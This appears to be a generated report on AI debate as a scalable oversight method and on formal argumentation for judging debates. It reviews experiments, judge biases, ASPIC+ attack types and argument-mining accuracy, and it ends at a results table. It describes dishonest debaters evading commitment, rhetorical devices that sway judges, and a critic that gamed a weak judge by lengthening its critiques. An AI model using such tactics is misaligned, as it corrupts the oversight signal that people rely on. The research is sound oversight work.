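# Judging AI Debates with Formal Argumentation and Critical Questions

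## AI debate and the judge's problem

AI debate is a method for overseeing AI systems. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides between them. Debate is meant to help with questions the judge could not settle alone, such as whether a long proof holds or whether a piece of code does what its author promised. It is part of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people can supervise systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves.

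In nearly every experiment with debate, the judge decides the outcome based on an impression of the transcript. Formal argumentation, a branch of logic and AI older than today's language models, offers explicit rules for this decision. Given a set of arguments and the conflicts between them, the rules determine which arguments a reader may accept.

### The game and its reward

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning. The verdict is also the training signal, so over many games training strengthens whatever behaviour won. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer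 without running a debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could not consider every argument for and against every destination, but does not need to. If both debaters play well, each picks the strongest reply available, so the single line of argument they produce is evidence about the whole tree of arguments they might have had.

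Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where this holds, a liar faces an opponent who benefits from exposing the lie, and training pushes both models towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. They also prove that, in an idealised version with perfect debaters, a judge who can perform only quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class includes perfect play in long board games and almost certainly goes far beyond what the judge could solve alone.

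But the judge in that theorem is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), which extends the theory, treats the judge as the rules for deciding the debate, plus a few questions to real people. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot evaluate a master's move but can count the score when the game ends. A debate in ordinary language has no score to count. Irving and colleagues suggest the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", but the judge still has to work out what is true.

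They worried about this themselves. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, perhaps no reply will dislodge it. And because the verdict is also the reward, a flaw in the judge does more than spoil single decisions: a judge who likes confident prose will, over enough games, train models to write confident prose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, asked what a developer would have to show before citing debate training as evidence that a system is safe. Reliable human input is one of their key assumptions. (Another is the absence of obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither the opponent nor the judge can locate at reasonable cost.)

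### How accurately judges decide

Researchers usually test whether the opponent helps by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues back. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judge could question the consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. They meant this setup as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a single model also tries to satisfy a person who may not be able to tell a true answer from one that is only plausible.

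The early experiments tested reading comprehension, with debaters who had read a short story and a judge who had not. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, many of them from a university debating team, and their judges found the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used models as debaters. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and model judges in 76% and 54%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it gave little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone. Much of the early gain seems to have come from debaters supplying evidence that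 the judge lacked.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) returns to the harder case, where nothing is hidden. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model, acting as the critic, reads the solution and states whether it agrees, with no side assigned to it. A weaker model then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract visual puzzles, all with answers that a program can check.

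The measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column below comes from a review of transcripts with correct verdicts. It gives the share in which the judge had worked through the problem itself, with the figure for consultancy first and the figure for debate second.

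| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate (points of macro-F1) | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
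| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges approved fewer incorrect solutions; their rate of approving them fell by 7 to 10 points. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge treats the critic's remarks as claims to check. Neither condition held in the two pairings with no gain. The critic was no better than the judge, and the judge, once it had a critic to read, largely stopped checking and summarised what the critic had written. The researchers call this explanation a hypothesis, and it rests on only five pairings.

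They also found that rebuttals hardly mattered. In the pairings that gained from debate, a judge who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as one who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This is awkward for a method built on the exchange between debaters. The rebuttals may have added nothing new, or these judges may have been unable to use what they added, and we can't determine which from the verdicts alone.

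Human judges may get more out of a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. The groups were balanced so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it close to 50%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so these judges went from below chance to somewhat above it. Results for the model judges varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

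### What a direct verdict leaves unexplained

In all these experiments, the judge reads the transcript and names a winner without using an explicit rule to decide. This report calls that method *direct judgement*. An invented example shows what it lacks.

A company must decide whether to deploy a software patch to its login service tonight. The overseer, the person responsible for the decision, has two models debate it. The first argues that the patch is safe to deploy because it passed every automated test. The second replies that the tests never run the code the patch changes, which ends a user's session. The first answers that a test added on Monday does run that code, and that the engineer who maintains the tests confirms this. The judge rules in favor of deploying.

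The reply about Monday's test may have decided the verdict, or the word "engineer" may have. The judge may also have thought the patch was fine before reading anything, or been swayed because the side in favour wrote more and spoke last. The overseer can ask the judge to explain, but *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached the verdict. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that their human judges got wrong. In 38% of them the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and in 13% the judge had relied on superficial behaviour. But they did this by hand after the debates, and they knew the right answers, which the overseer of the patch does not.

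Presentation probably sways judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates one side, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, used a rhetorical device: greater length, jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early fact that it kept returning to. The devices moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points. There was too little data to confirm an effect for any one device. The researchers had also kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6-point shift does not measure the effect of rhetoric in general. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used the device.

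Order seemed to matter even more in the same study. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of that gap may come from differences in the stories' difficulty. Order also affects model judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in which models compare pairs of responses (not debates), reports that judges kept their verdict in an average of only 64.8% of comparisons when the order of the responses was swapped.

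Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use these devices, but a model can also learn them in training without being told to. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs with no word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic was winning on almost every problem, whether it was right or wrong. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped this, and debate training then did better than training with the judge alone. However, the limit may not leave a critic enough room to make a sound but complicated objection.

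### What a procedure should deliver

An overseer can ask four things of a procedure for judging debates. First, it should give a reason for the verdict that she can inspect. In the patch debate, she should be able to see that the decision depended on Monday's test, and then look at the test. Second, different judges who apply the procedure to the same transcript should reach the same verdict, which model judges often fail to do when they read without a set procedure. Third, it should resist manipulation, so that a debater gains nothing from padding, using jargon or withholding what it knows. Fourth, the side that wins should be right more often than the side that loses.

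A judging rule can be explicit and repeatable without being accurate. If the rule is that whoever speaks first wins, the reason for the verdict is clear and every judge will agree on the result, but the result has no connection with the truth. Direct judgement has some connection with the truth, as the accuracy figures show, but it is much less explicit and repeatable. The hard part of designing a formal rule is making it accurate as well as explicit and repeatable.

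The rules apply to arguments and to two relations between them. An *argument* is a claim together with a reason for it. One argument *attacks* another if accepting the first gives a reason to reject the second, and *supports* it if accepting the first gives a reason to accept the second. In the patch debate, the point about untested code attacks the opening argument from the tests. The reply about Monday's test attacks that point, and the engineer's confirmation supports the reply. Tone doesn't matter, so a courteous correction counts as an attack, while an insult usually does not.

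A judge can use these in steps. First, the judge draws the transcript as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack or support. A fixed rule then determines which arguments stand; Zhang and colleagues describe such frameworks as a formal account of which arguments survive a dialogue. Here the reply about Monday's test faces no attack, so it stands, the objection falls, and the case for deployment survives. An argument may survive only because nobody thought of the right reply, so the judge then asks standard questions about those that remain, such as whether the engineer is in a position to know and whether she really said it. Last, the overseer checks the verdict before relying on it, for instance by finding how small a change to the graph would overturn it. In this debate one missing arrow is enough, because if whoever draws the graph overlooks the reply about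 Monday's test, the same rule, applied correctly, blocks the patch.

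## Turning a transcript into a graph of arguments

Whoever draws the graph decides what counts as one argument and which arguments conflict, and the rule applied afterwards takes those decisions as inputs. A fuller debate about the same patch, with new evidence on both sides, shows how much there is to decide. Models A and B disagree about whether the patch is safe to deploy.

| Argument | Debater | Statement |
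|---|---|---|
| a | A | The patch is safe because it passes all 400 tests. |
| b | B | The tests do not cover the login module that the patch changes. |
| c | A | The security expert Dr Lee reviewed that module by hand and found no fault. |
| d | B | An email shows that Lee reviewed only an earlier version. |
| e | A | The review log shows that Lee reviewed the final version. |

In the graph, b attacks a, c attacks b, d attacks c, and d and e attack each other. Some of these attacks depend on things that neither debater said.

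### From turns to arguments

The Centre for Argument Technology's *A Quick Start Guide to Inference Anchoring Theory (IAT)* (2023) is a manual for people who diagram dialogue by hand. Analysts have applied the theory to over 3.5 million words in fifteen languages.

The analyst first divides each turn into units. A unit is any stretch of text that supports, opposes or restates something else, so the analyst omits phrases such as "so" and "I think that". Reported speech becomes two units, because a listener can accept that someone said something without accepting that it is true. Turn d therefore becomes a premise about what the email shows and a claim that Lee reviewed only an earlier version.

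Each unit must then make sense to someone who has not seen the transcript. In c, "that module" becomes "the login module as the patch changes it". The analyst should add only what this requires, to stay close to what the debaters said.

Speakers also leave out whole premises. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) give the example of someone who says that the forecast predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella. The argument needs the unstated rule that people should take umbrellas when the forecast predicts rain, and they call a graph without such links "partial and potentially misleading". In the patch debate, the important missing premise is in b. As worded, b is only about the tests and c is only about Lee, so a reader could accept both. They conflict if B also assumes that nobody has checked the module in any other way.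 Once the analyst writes that assumption down, c contradicts it.

A language model can fill such gaps. Feng and Hunter give the model a premise, a claim, and a label stating whether the premise supports or contradicts the claim, and the model writes the missing steps. Software then translates everything into logic and tests whether the claim now follows from the premises or conflicts with them. But this method needs the label first, which makes it somewhat circular for a judge who is still working out which arguments attack which. Given the label "contradiction", a model will write a premise that makes c contradict b, whether or not B assumed it.

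Next the analyst merges repetitions. If A had mentioned the 400 tests in every turn, the graph should still contain only one argument from the tests, so that A gains nothing by repeating it. In a *rephrasing*, by contrast, the second statement narrows or generalises the first, and the Centre keeps both and links them. The system in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026), a chain of prompts that turns text into a graph, merges more freely. It combines units that paraphrase one another, elaborate the same point or form a single chain of reasoning. Users who want finer detail can skip this step.

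The analyst marks the attacks and supports last. The Centre's test for an attack is whether one person could coherently hold both statements. No one could coherently hold both "this dress is green" and "this dress is blue", so they conflict. An analyst who also draws supports would add one from e to c, since the log is evidence for what A said about Lee's review. The analyst should mark only the relations the speakers intended, even when others would improve the argument.

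The test for conflict works poorly for b and a, though, because a person can coherently believe that the patch passes all 400 tests, that the tests miss the login module, and even that the patch is safe. B objects to the inference from passing the tests to being safe, and that objection can be right even if the patch does pass the tests and is safe.

### Three kinds of attack

ASPIC+ is a framework for describing what arguments are made of and where an attack can land. In the version that Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, set out for newcomers, an argument starts from premises and applies rules to reach a conclusion. Some premises are axioms, which nobody may attack, and the rest are *ordinary premises*. A *strict* rule guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true. A *defeasible* rule only creates a presumption in its favour, as in "witnesses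 usually tell the truth". Every defeasible rule *r* that is open to challenge has a name, *n*(*r*), which is a sentence stating that the rule applies. There are then three ways for an argument X to attack an argument Y:

- X *undermines* Y if X concludes ¬φ, where φ is an ordinary premise of Y.
- X *rebuts* Y if X concludes ¬φ, where φ is something Y concludes by a defeasible rule.
- X *undercuts* Y if X concludes ¬*n*(*r*), where *r* is a defeasible rule that Y uses.

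Anyone who accepts the premises of a strict step has to accept its conclusion, so an objector can attack only the premises. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) illustrates undercutting with the standard example, taken from the philosopher John Pollock, of an object that looks red. Learning that a red light is shining on the object removes the reason for thinking it is red, but gives no reason for thinking it is some other colour.

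In the patch debate, b undercuts a by giving a reason not to apply the rule that patches which pass their tests are usually safe. Someone can accept b without disputing the 400 passes or claiming that the patch is unsafe.

Argument c undermines b by attacking the premise the analyst had to restore, that nobody has checked the module in any other way. Argument d also undermines c, because c has the premise that Lee reviewed the module as the patch changes it, and the conclusion of d is that she did not. Arguments d and e rebut each other because their conclusions cannot both be true and each depends on a defeasible rule. One rule is that emails are usually right, and the other is that review logs are usually right.

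A different analyst might call d an undercutter. If the premise of c is only that Lee reviewed the login module, with no version mentioned, then d is compatible with the premise and attacks only the inference from the review to the patch. The arrow in the graph is the same, but the label can matter because ASPIC+ allows a judge to rank arguments by strength. Undermining and rebutting attacks fail if their target ranks higher, while undercutting attacks succeed whatever the ranking. So a judge who trusted A's account of the review more than the email could dismiss d if it were labeled an underminer, but not if it were labeled an undercutter.

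Some logicians would remove the ambiguity by turning every undercutter into an attack on a hidden premise, such as "nothing unusual is going on here". Modgil and Prakken reply that critics have found that such translations tend to produce counterintuitive results. They also see merit in modelling how people ordinarily argue, by jumping to a conclusion and withdrawing it if they have to.

c does not attack d in return because in ASPIC+ only an argument's final conclusion determines what it attacks. c concludes that someone has checked the changed code, which could be true even if Lee saw only an earlier version. Strictly, the premise of c is a small argument of its own, which would attack d. The five-argument graph leaves it out because A offers no evidence for the premise until e.

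### Coarse or fine units

Coarse units, such as one argument per turn, keep the graph small enough for an overseer to compare with the transcript in a minute. Splitting turns into finer units lets an attack target the exact part of a turn it concerns, which can change the shape of the graph.

Suppose the analyst splits b into b1, that the tests do not cover the login module, and b2, that nobody has checked the module in any other way. Then b1 undercuts a by itself. Argument c attacks only b2, because Lee's review does not change what the tests cover. In the original graph, c defended a by attacking the only argument against it. After the split, nothing attacks b1, so c no longer defends a and becomes a separate argument for deploying the patch. Both graphs are reasonable readings of the same sentence, and the choice between them depends on whether B meant that the tests are no evidence about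 the module or that the module is unchecked. The rest of the example keeps b whole.

Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, found the same sensitivity in a published example. Tom proposes a hike. Ben objects that the clouds mean rain. Tom answers that they are morning mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says the clouds are not mist but will not bring rain either, so the hike can go ahead. Earlier researchers had drawn each turn as one argument attacking the turn before it, which made Dan an indirect opponent of the hike he was defending. They concluded that attacks alone were inadequate and added support arrows, which made the hike acceptable outright.

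Prakken and de Winter rebuilt the example in ASPIC+, with separate premises, steps and conclusions. Dan no longer counted against the hike, and the dispute was about whether the day would be rainy, sunny or cloudy but dry. Nothing the three friends said resolved that, so both hiking and cancelling were defensible and neither was established. Prakken and de Winter warn that analysts get ad hoc results when they draw graphs straight from ordinary language without a theory of what arguments and attacks are.

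Finer units also require a decision about how premises combine. If A says in a single statement that the patch passes 400 tests and that Lee found no fault, Pirozelli and colleagues would ask whether the premises are *linked*, so that they support the conclusion only together, or *convergent*, so that each is a reason by itself. If B refutes one premise, B defeats the whole argument if the premises are linked, but only one of A's two reasons if they are convergent.

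### Who marks the attacks

The debaters can build the graph themselves. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* describes formal dialogues in which every move after the first replies to exactly one earlier move, so the transcript is already a tree. This reduces the need for interpretation, which is hard when speakers write freely. In *Working on the argument pipeline*, Wyner, van Engers and Hunter (2016) considered 697 public comments on whether to pay people to recycle and noted that nothing checks whether the analyst has understood what the commenter meant. They propose that participants write in a restricted form of English and mark premises, claims and contradictions themselves. They admit that a restricted language can express less, and the 19 sentences in their worked example differ greatly from the original comments.

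Making debaters commit themselves can also make evasion harder. Barnes and Christiano report in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that in free-form debates about physics problems, the dishonest debater could often avoid committing to a clear position and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of its case. They moved to formats in which the debaters choose one claim and the next round concerns only that claim. But a debater also has a stake in the outcome, and can declare that its point attacks an argument when it doesn't.

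A third model has no side to defend and can treat every debate alike, but this doesn't guarantee that it will identify the relations between arguments accurately. The system of Pirozelli and colleagues first identifies the main conclusion, then asks a model which units support or attack it, and repeats the question for each unit it finds. A person may know more about the subject and can ask the debaters what they meant. However, this takes time, and trained annotators also disagree, sometimes because the passage is ambiguous.

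Two of these methods can miss the arrow from d to e. When debaters declare their own attacks, B cannot declare one on e while making point d, because e does not exist yet. Unless B gets another turn, only the arrow from e to d appears. The system built by Pirozelli and colleagues also leaves out the arrow from d to e. To keep the graph free of circles, it considers only units it has not already visited, and it visits d before e. In both cases the graph shows no reply to e, A's last statement, even though d and e contradict each other. Analysts following the Centre's manual avoid this problem by drawing a mutual conflict as two arrows.

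### Whether a bare denial counts

Suppose B had answered c with only "No, she didn't". For the Centre, this is a counterposition and creates a conflict, whereas "Why do you think so?" only asks for grounds. Modgil counts even the question as an attacking reply, because whoever asserts something has to be ready to defend it. A reason given in answer then attacks the question. In ASPIC+, the analyst decides. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) restates the ASPIC+ definition of an argument, under which a single premise is already a trivial argument, so "No" can attack if the analyst admits it as a premise.

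Counting every denial would let a debater object to anything with one word and force its opponent to keep defending the obvious. But if denials never count, a made-up claim stands whenever the other side has no evidence against it. A reasonable compromise is to count a denial against a claim only until the debater who made the claim gives a reason for it. Under that rule, "No, she didn't" would count against c, where A asserts without support that the review took place, but not against e, which cites the log.

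### The choices in working systems

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) sorts existing methods into a four-stage workflow. The methods differ in what they do at each stage and in how much they leave to a language model.

| Stage | What has to be settled | Some options in use |
|---|---|---|
| Argument construction | What the arguments are and how they relate | A model generates arguments for and against a claim; agents write them on behalf of the speakers; each retrieved document is one argument |
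| Acceptability assessment | How much each argument or arrow should count | Scores from a model; one starting value for all; a fixed priority among sources |
| Formal reasoning | Which rule to apply to the graph | A rule that accepts some arguments; a rule that computes a strength for each |
| Decision | How the result becomes a verdict | A threshold; a model that sees the result and then answers |

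Han and colleagues designed two methods that build their graphs very differently. In the method for debates, an agent for each speaker writes an argument and declares whether it supports or attacks the answer under discussion. At the next level, each agent writes one supporting and one attacking argument and chooses a target for each. With two speakers and two levels, the graph has seven points, counting the answer. The agents may use the model's own knowledge, so the graph can contain reasons that nobody gave in the debate. These reasons might fill a real gap, but an overseer won't find them in the transcript.

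The other method is for retrieved evidence. A model labels pairs of items as supporting, contradicting or neither, and each item gets a credibility score. When two items contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. If the review log (e) scored higher than the email (d), e would attack d but not the reverse. If they scored the same, neither would attack the other, and the graph would contain two contradictory records of Lee's review without showing the conflict.

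## How accurately models recover arguments from text

Drawing the patch graph by hand took several decisions, even though the debate had only five short turns. An overseer with hundreds of debates to judge would want a model to do it. *Argument mining* is the automatic extraction of arguments and their relations from text, and some tools already connect it to a formal rule. *ARGUS*, by Caputo, Greco and La Cava, describes a tool in which language models extract the graph and a solver then works out which arguments stand.

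### Four tasks and their scores

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) divides recovering arguments from text into four tasks: finding the stretches of text that are arguments, labeling each one (as a premise or a claim, for example), deciding which pairs are related, and deciding whether each relation is an attack or a support. A model that does well on one task may do poorly on another. For example, it may correctly label every relation it finds but miss most of the relations in the text.

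Suppose a model reads the patch debate and draws four arrows. Three match the analyst's graph (b to a, c to b, and e to d), but the fourth (e to a) does not. *Precision* is the share of the model's arrows that are correct, here 3/4. *Recall* is the share of the analyst's arrows that the model found, here 3/5. *F1* combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.67 here and is low whenever either precision or recall is low. Both arrows the model missed start at d, so B's email doesn't count against anything in the model's graph.

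### How far people agree

These scores use a human annotation as the right answer, but annotators disagree with one another. Raw agreement can overstate how consistent they are, because some of it occurs by chance. If two annotators each mark 80% of pairs as unrelated, 10% as attacks and 10% as supports, they would agree on 66% of pairs even if they labeled at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is observed agreement and c is agreement expected by chance. Annotators who agreed on 80% of those pairs would have a kappa of only 0.41.

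Human annotators agreed least on real political debate. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026), people with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament as attack, support or neither. Two people labelled each pair, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 76.6% of pairs, and kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 depending on the topic. Agreement was higher on tidier material. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of debate graphs on which annotators had reached kappas of 0.70 and 0.74.

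Annotators also agree more about where an argument is than about what it is connected to. The survey *Large Language Models in Argument Mining* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) reports that chance-corrected agreement in IAM, a large corpus, was 0.79 on the boundaries of arguments, 0.63 on which side they took, and 0.57 on which evidence belonged to which claim. If experts disagree about a quarter of the relations, a model that matched the final labels 95% of the time would mostly have learned the habits of one team of annotators.

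### Finding and labelling arguments

For several years the best scores came from small BERT-family models trained and tested on different sentences from the same labelled collection. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) trained four models on each of 17 such collections and tested them on all the others. The models only had to classify each sentence as an argument or not. When tested on the collection they were trained on, the best models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.79. On other collections, 97% of results fell below that average and 62% fell below 0.65. Guessing would score about 0.5.

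Feger and colleagues then deleted punctuation and function words, including words such as "because" and "therefore" that signal reasoning. This removed about half of each sentence, so that one about transport became "increase routes people transport easily". On unfamiliar collections, the scores of three of the four models fell by at most 0.02. These models had apparently relied on topic words that coincided with the label and learned little about how arguments are built. The fourth model, which had extra training on the structure of arguments, did best on unfamiliar collections, but its score fell the most (0.05) when the function words were removed. The collections also define an argument differently, which was part of the problem. In one, arguments were identified by five expressions, including "so", "if" and "but".

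A large model that works from a prompt isn't trained on a particular collection of arguments, so it can't overfit to one. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, asked several such models to classify sentences on eight controversial topics as for, against, or no argument. GPT-5.2 was right 78.0% of the time. It was right 91.9% of the time on material from debating websites, where every item was an argument and the model only had to identify its side. Some of that gap comes from having two options instead of three, but the models' most common error on the first task was to treat a neutral sentence as an argument. Asking the same question in four wordings and taking a vote raised accuracy on the first task to 80.4% for GPT-5.2, and from 77.2% to 82.1% for the open model gpt-oss-120B.

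An overseer of an AI debate needs least help identifying which side an argument takes, because each debater mostly argues for its assigned answer. Finding where each unit of an argument starts and ends is a bigger problem. On 42 short textbook arguments, the system built by Pirozelli and colleagues found the units with 80% precision and 73% recall, and found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. In many of the mismatches, the system had merged two sentences that the textbook kept apart, which can be a reasonable reading. On benchmarks that accept a unit only if it matches the annotator's exactly, the system's F1 was 60% for medical abstracts and 33% for student essays, while a 2022 model trained for the task had reached 71% and 85%.

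Given the correct units, the same system sorted them into main claims, claims and premises with an F1 of about 62% on both benchmarks. Misclassifying a unit does little harm if the rule applied next uses only the arrows between units.

Two other results suggest that models recover arguments more accurately when they are told which ones to look for, and that they may be less accurate on specialist text. Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Argument Mining*, tested four models on more than 2,000 online comments and found that they performed well overall, but the researchers had given the models a predefined set of arguments to look for. An overseer could get some of the same benefit by having each debater list its claims at the start. *Contemporary LLMs struggle with extracting formal legal arguments* (2025) reports that large models, whether prompted or fine-tuned, did not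 beat a smaller model trained on legal documents.

### Deciding what is related to what

In *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process, from raw conversation to finished graph. Their three collections follow Inference Anchoring Theory, which the Centre for Argument Technology's manual also uses, but reduce its relations to attacks and supports. QT30 comes from the BBC discussion programme *Question Time*, US2016reddit from Reddit comments on the 2016 US presidential debates, and RIP1 from people solving a mystery together. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, given five worked examples. An argument counted as found if it overlapped the annotated text by at least half.

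| Collection | Arguments: precision / recall | Relations: precision / recall | Relations at least three sentences apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT30 | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.44 / 0.22 | 8% |
| US2016reddit | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.17 | 26% |
| RIP1 | 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.08 | 25% |

Even on QT30, which also supplied the worked examples, the model recovered only about a fifth of the relations, and more than half of the relations it proposed were wrong. Confusing attack with support was rare. On QT30, this model missed 763 relations, invented 204, and mislabeled only 18, although QT30 has about six supports for every attack, which makes the label easier to guess. Another 921 relations could not be scored because one of the arguments they connected had no match on the other side of the comparison.

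The models missed some relations because they mostly linked neighbouring sentences, while in two of the collections a quarter of the relations connect sentences further apart. Other missed relations depend on context, as when a Reddit user's "You are wrong" answers an earlier "he's killing it". The instructions may have led to more misses. Bhargava and colleagues told the models to mark a relation only where the text had a clear, explicit link, such as "because" or "however", and to leave it out if unsure. No reply in the patch debate contains such a word, so a model that followed these instructions strictly could return the five arguments with no relations between them.

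Models do much better when someone else has chosen the pairs. Cunningham and colleagues gave their models one pair at a time from the European Parliament debates and asked whether the relation was attack, support or neither.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on eight other collections | 0.21 | 0.27 |

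Sonnet's 74% is close to the 76.6% of pairs on which two experts agreed. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Sonnet was scored against the settled label and the experts were compared with each other, but labels this uncertain leave little room to measure further progress. The trained Llama model did worse than picking one of the three labels at random. That is one model on one dataset, but it fits what Feger and colleagues found for smaller models on an easier task. Worked examples didn't reliably help here either. They raised Haiku 4.5's score by one point and cut Qwen3 30B's from 64% to 45%.

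A score on chosen pairs overstates how good a full graph would be, because most pairs of arguments in a debate are unrelated. Suppose a transcript has 40 arguments, and 39 of them each attack or support one other argument. Of the 780 possible pairs, 741 are unrelated. A model that wrongly links only 5% of those will add about 37 false links. If it also finds 90% of the true relations, it will add about 35 correct links, so roughly half of its graph will be wrong. A model could make fewer errors on a real debate by using the order of the turns to rule out many pairs, but false links matter more as the transcript gets longer.

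Pirozelli and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to finding the units of an argument, while Bhargava and colleagues attribute it to linking them. When Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct units, F1 for linking rose from 21% to 52% on medical abstracts and from under 1% to 23% on student essays. Much of the disagreement comes from scoring that requires exact boundaries, because a relation is then counted as missed if its units are segmented even slightly differently. But 23% is still poor, so linking is also hard even with correct units, at least in the essays, which were longer than the abstracts.

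### A test on flattened debates

Sanayei and colleagues tested whether models can follow the structure of a debate without being shown it. They started from 22 human-drawn graphs containing 325 arguments and 303 relations in total. Three graphs covered the acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and the other 19 covered short debates from DebatePedia, a website of pro and con arguments, with about 13 arguments each. They removed the relations, listed the arguments in their original order as numbered turns, and asked each model to rank them from strongest to weakest.

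The reference ranking came from a formula called QuAD, which does use the arrows. Every argument starts with a score of 0.5, which attackers lower and supporters raise, and a strong attacker counts for more than a weak one. An argument with one unopposed supporter rises to 0.75, and one with a single unopposed attacker falls to 0.25. The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

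The researchers ran the test three times on each of four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. Some prompts asked only for a ranking. The step-by-step prompts had the model discuss each argument and list the attacks and supports before ranking, so the researchers could also score the resulting graph. In the table, "12AM" is *Twelve Angry Men*. The figures are averages over the four models, except the graph F1 of 0.59, which leaves out Command R+.

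| Prompt | ρ, DebatePedia | ρ, 12AM | Graph F1, DebatePedia | Graph F1, 12AM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | 0.11 | – | – |
| One example | 0.26 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Step by step | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Step by step, one worked example | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Step by step, three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

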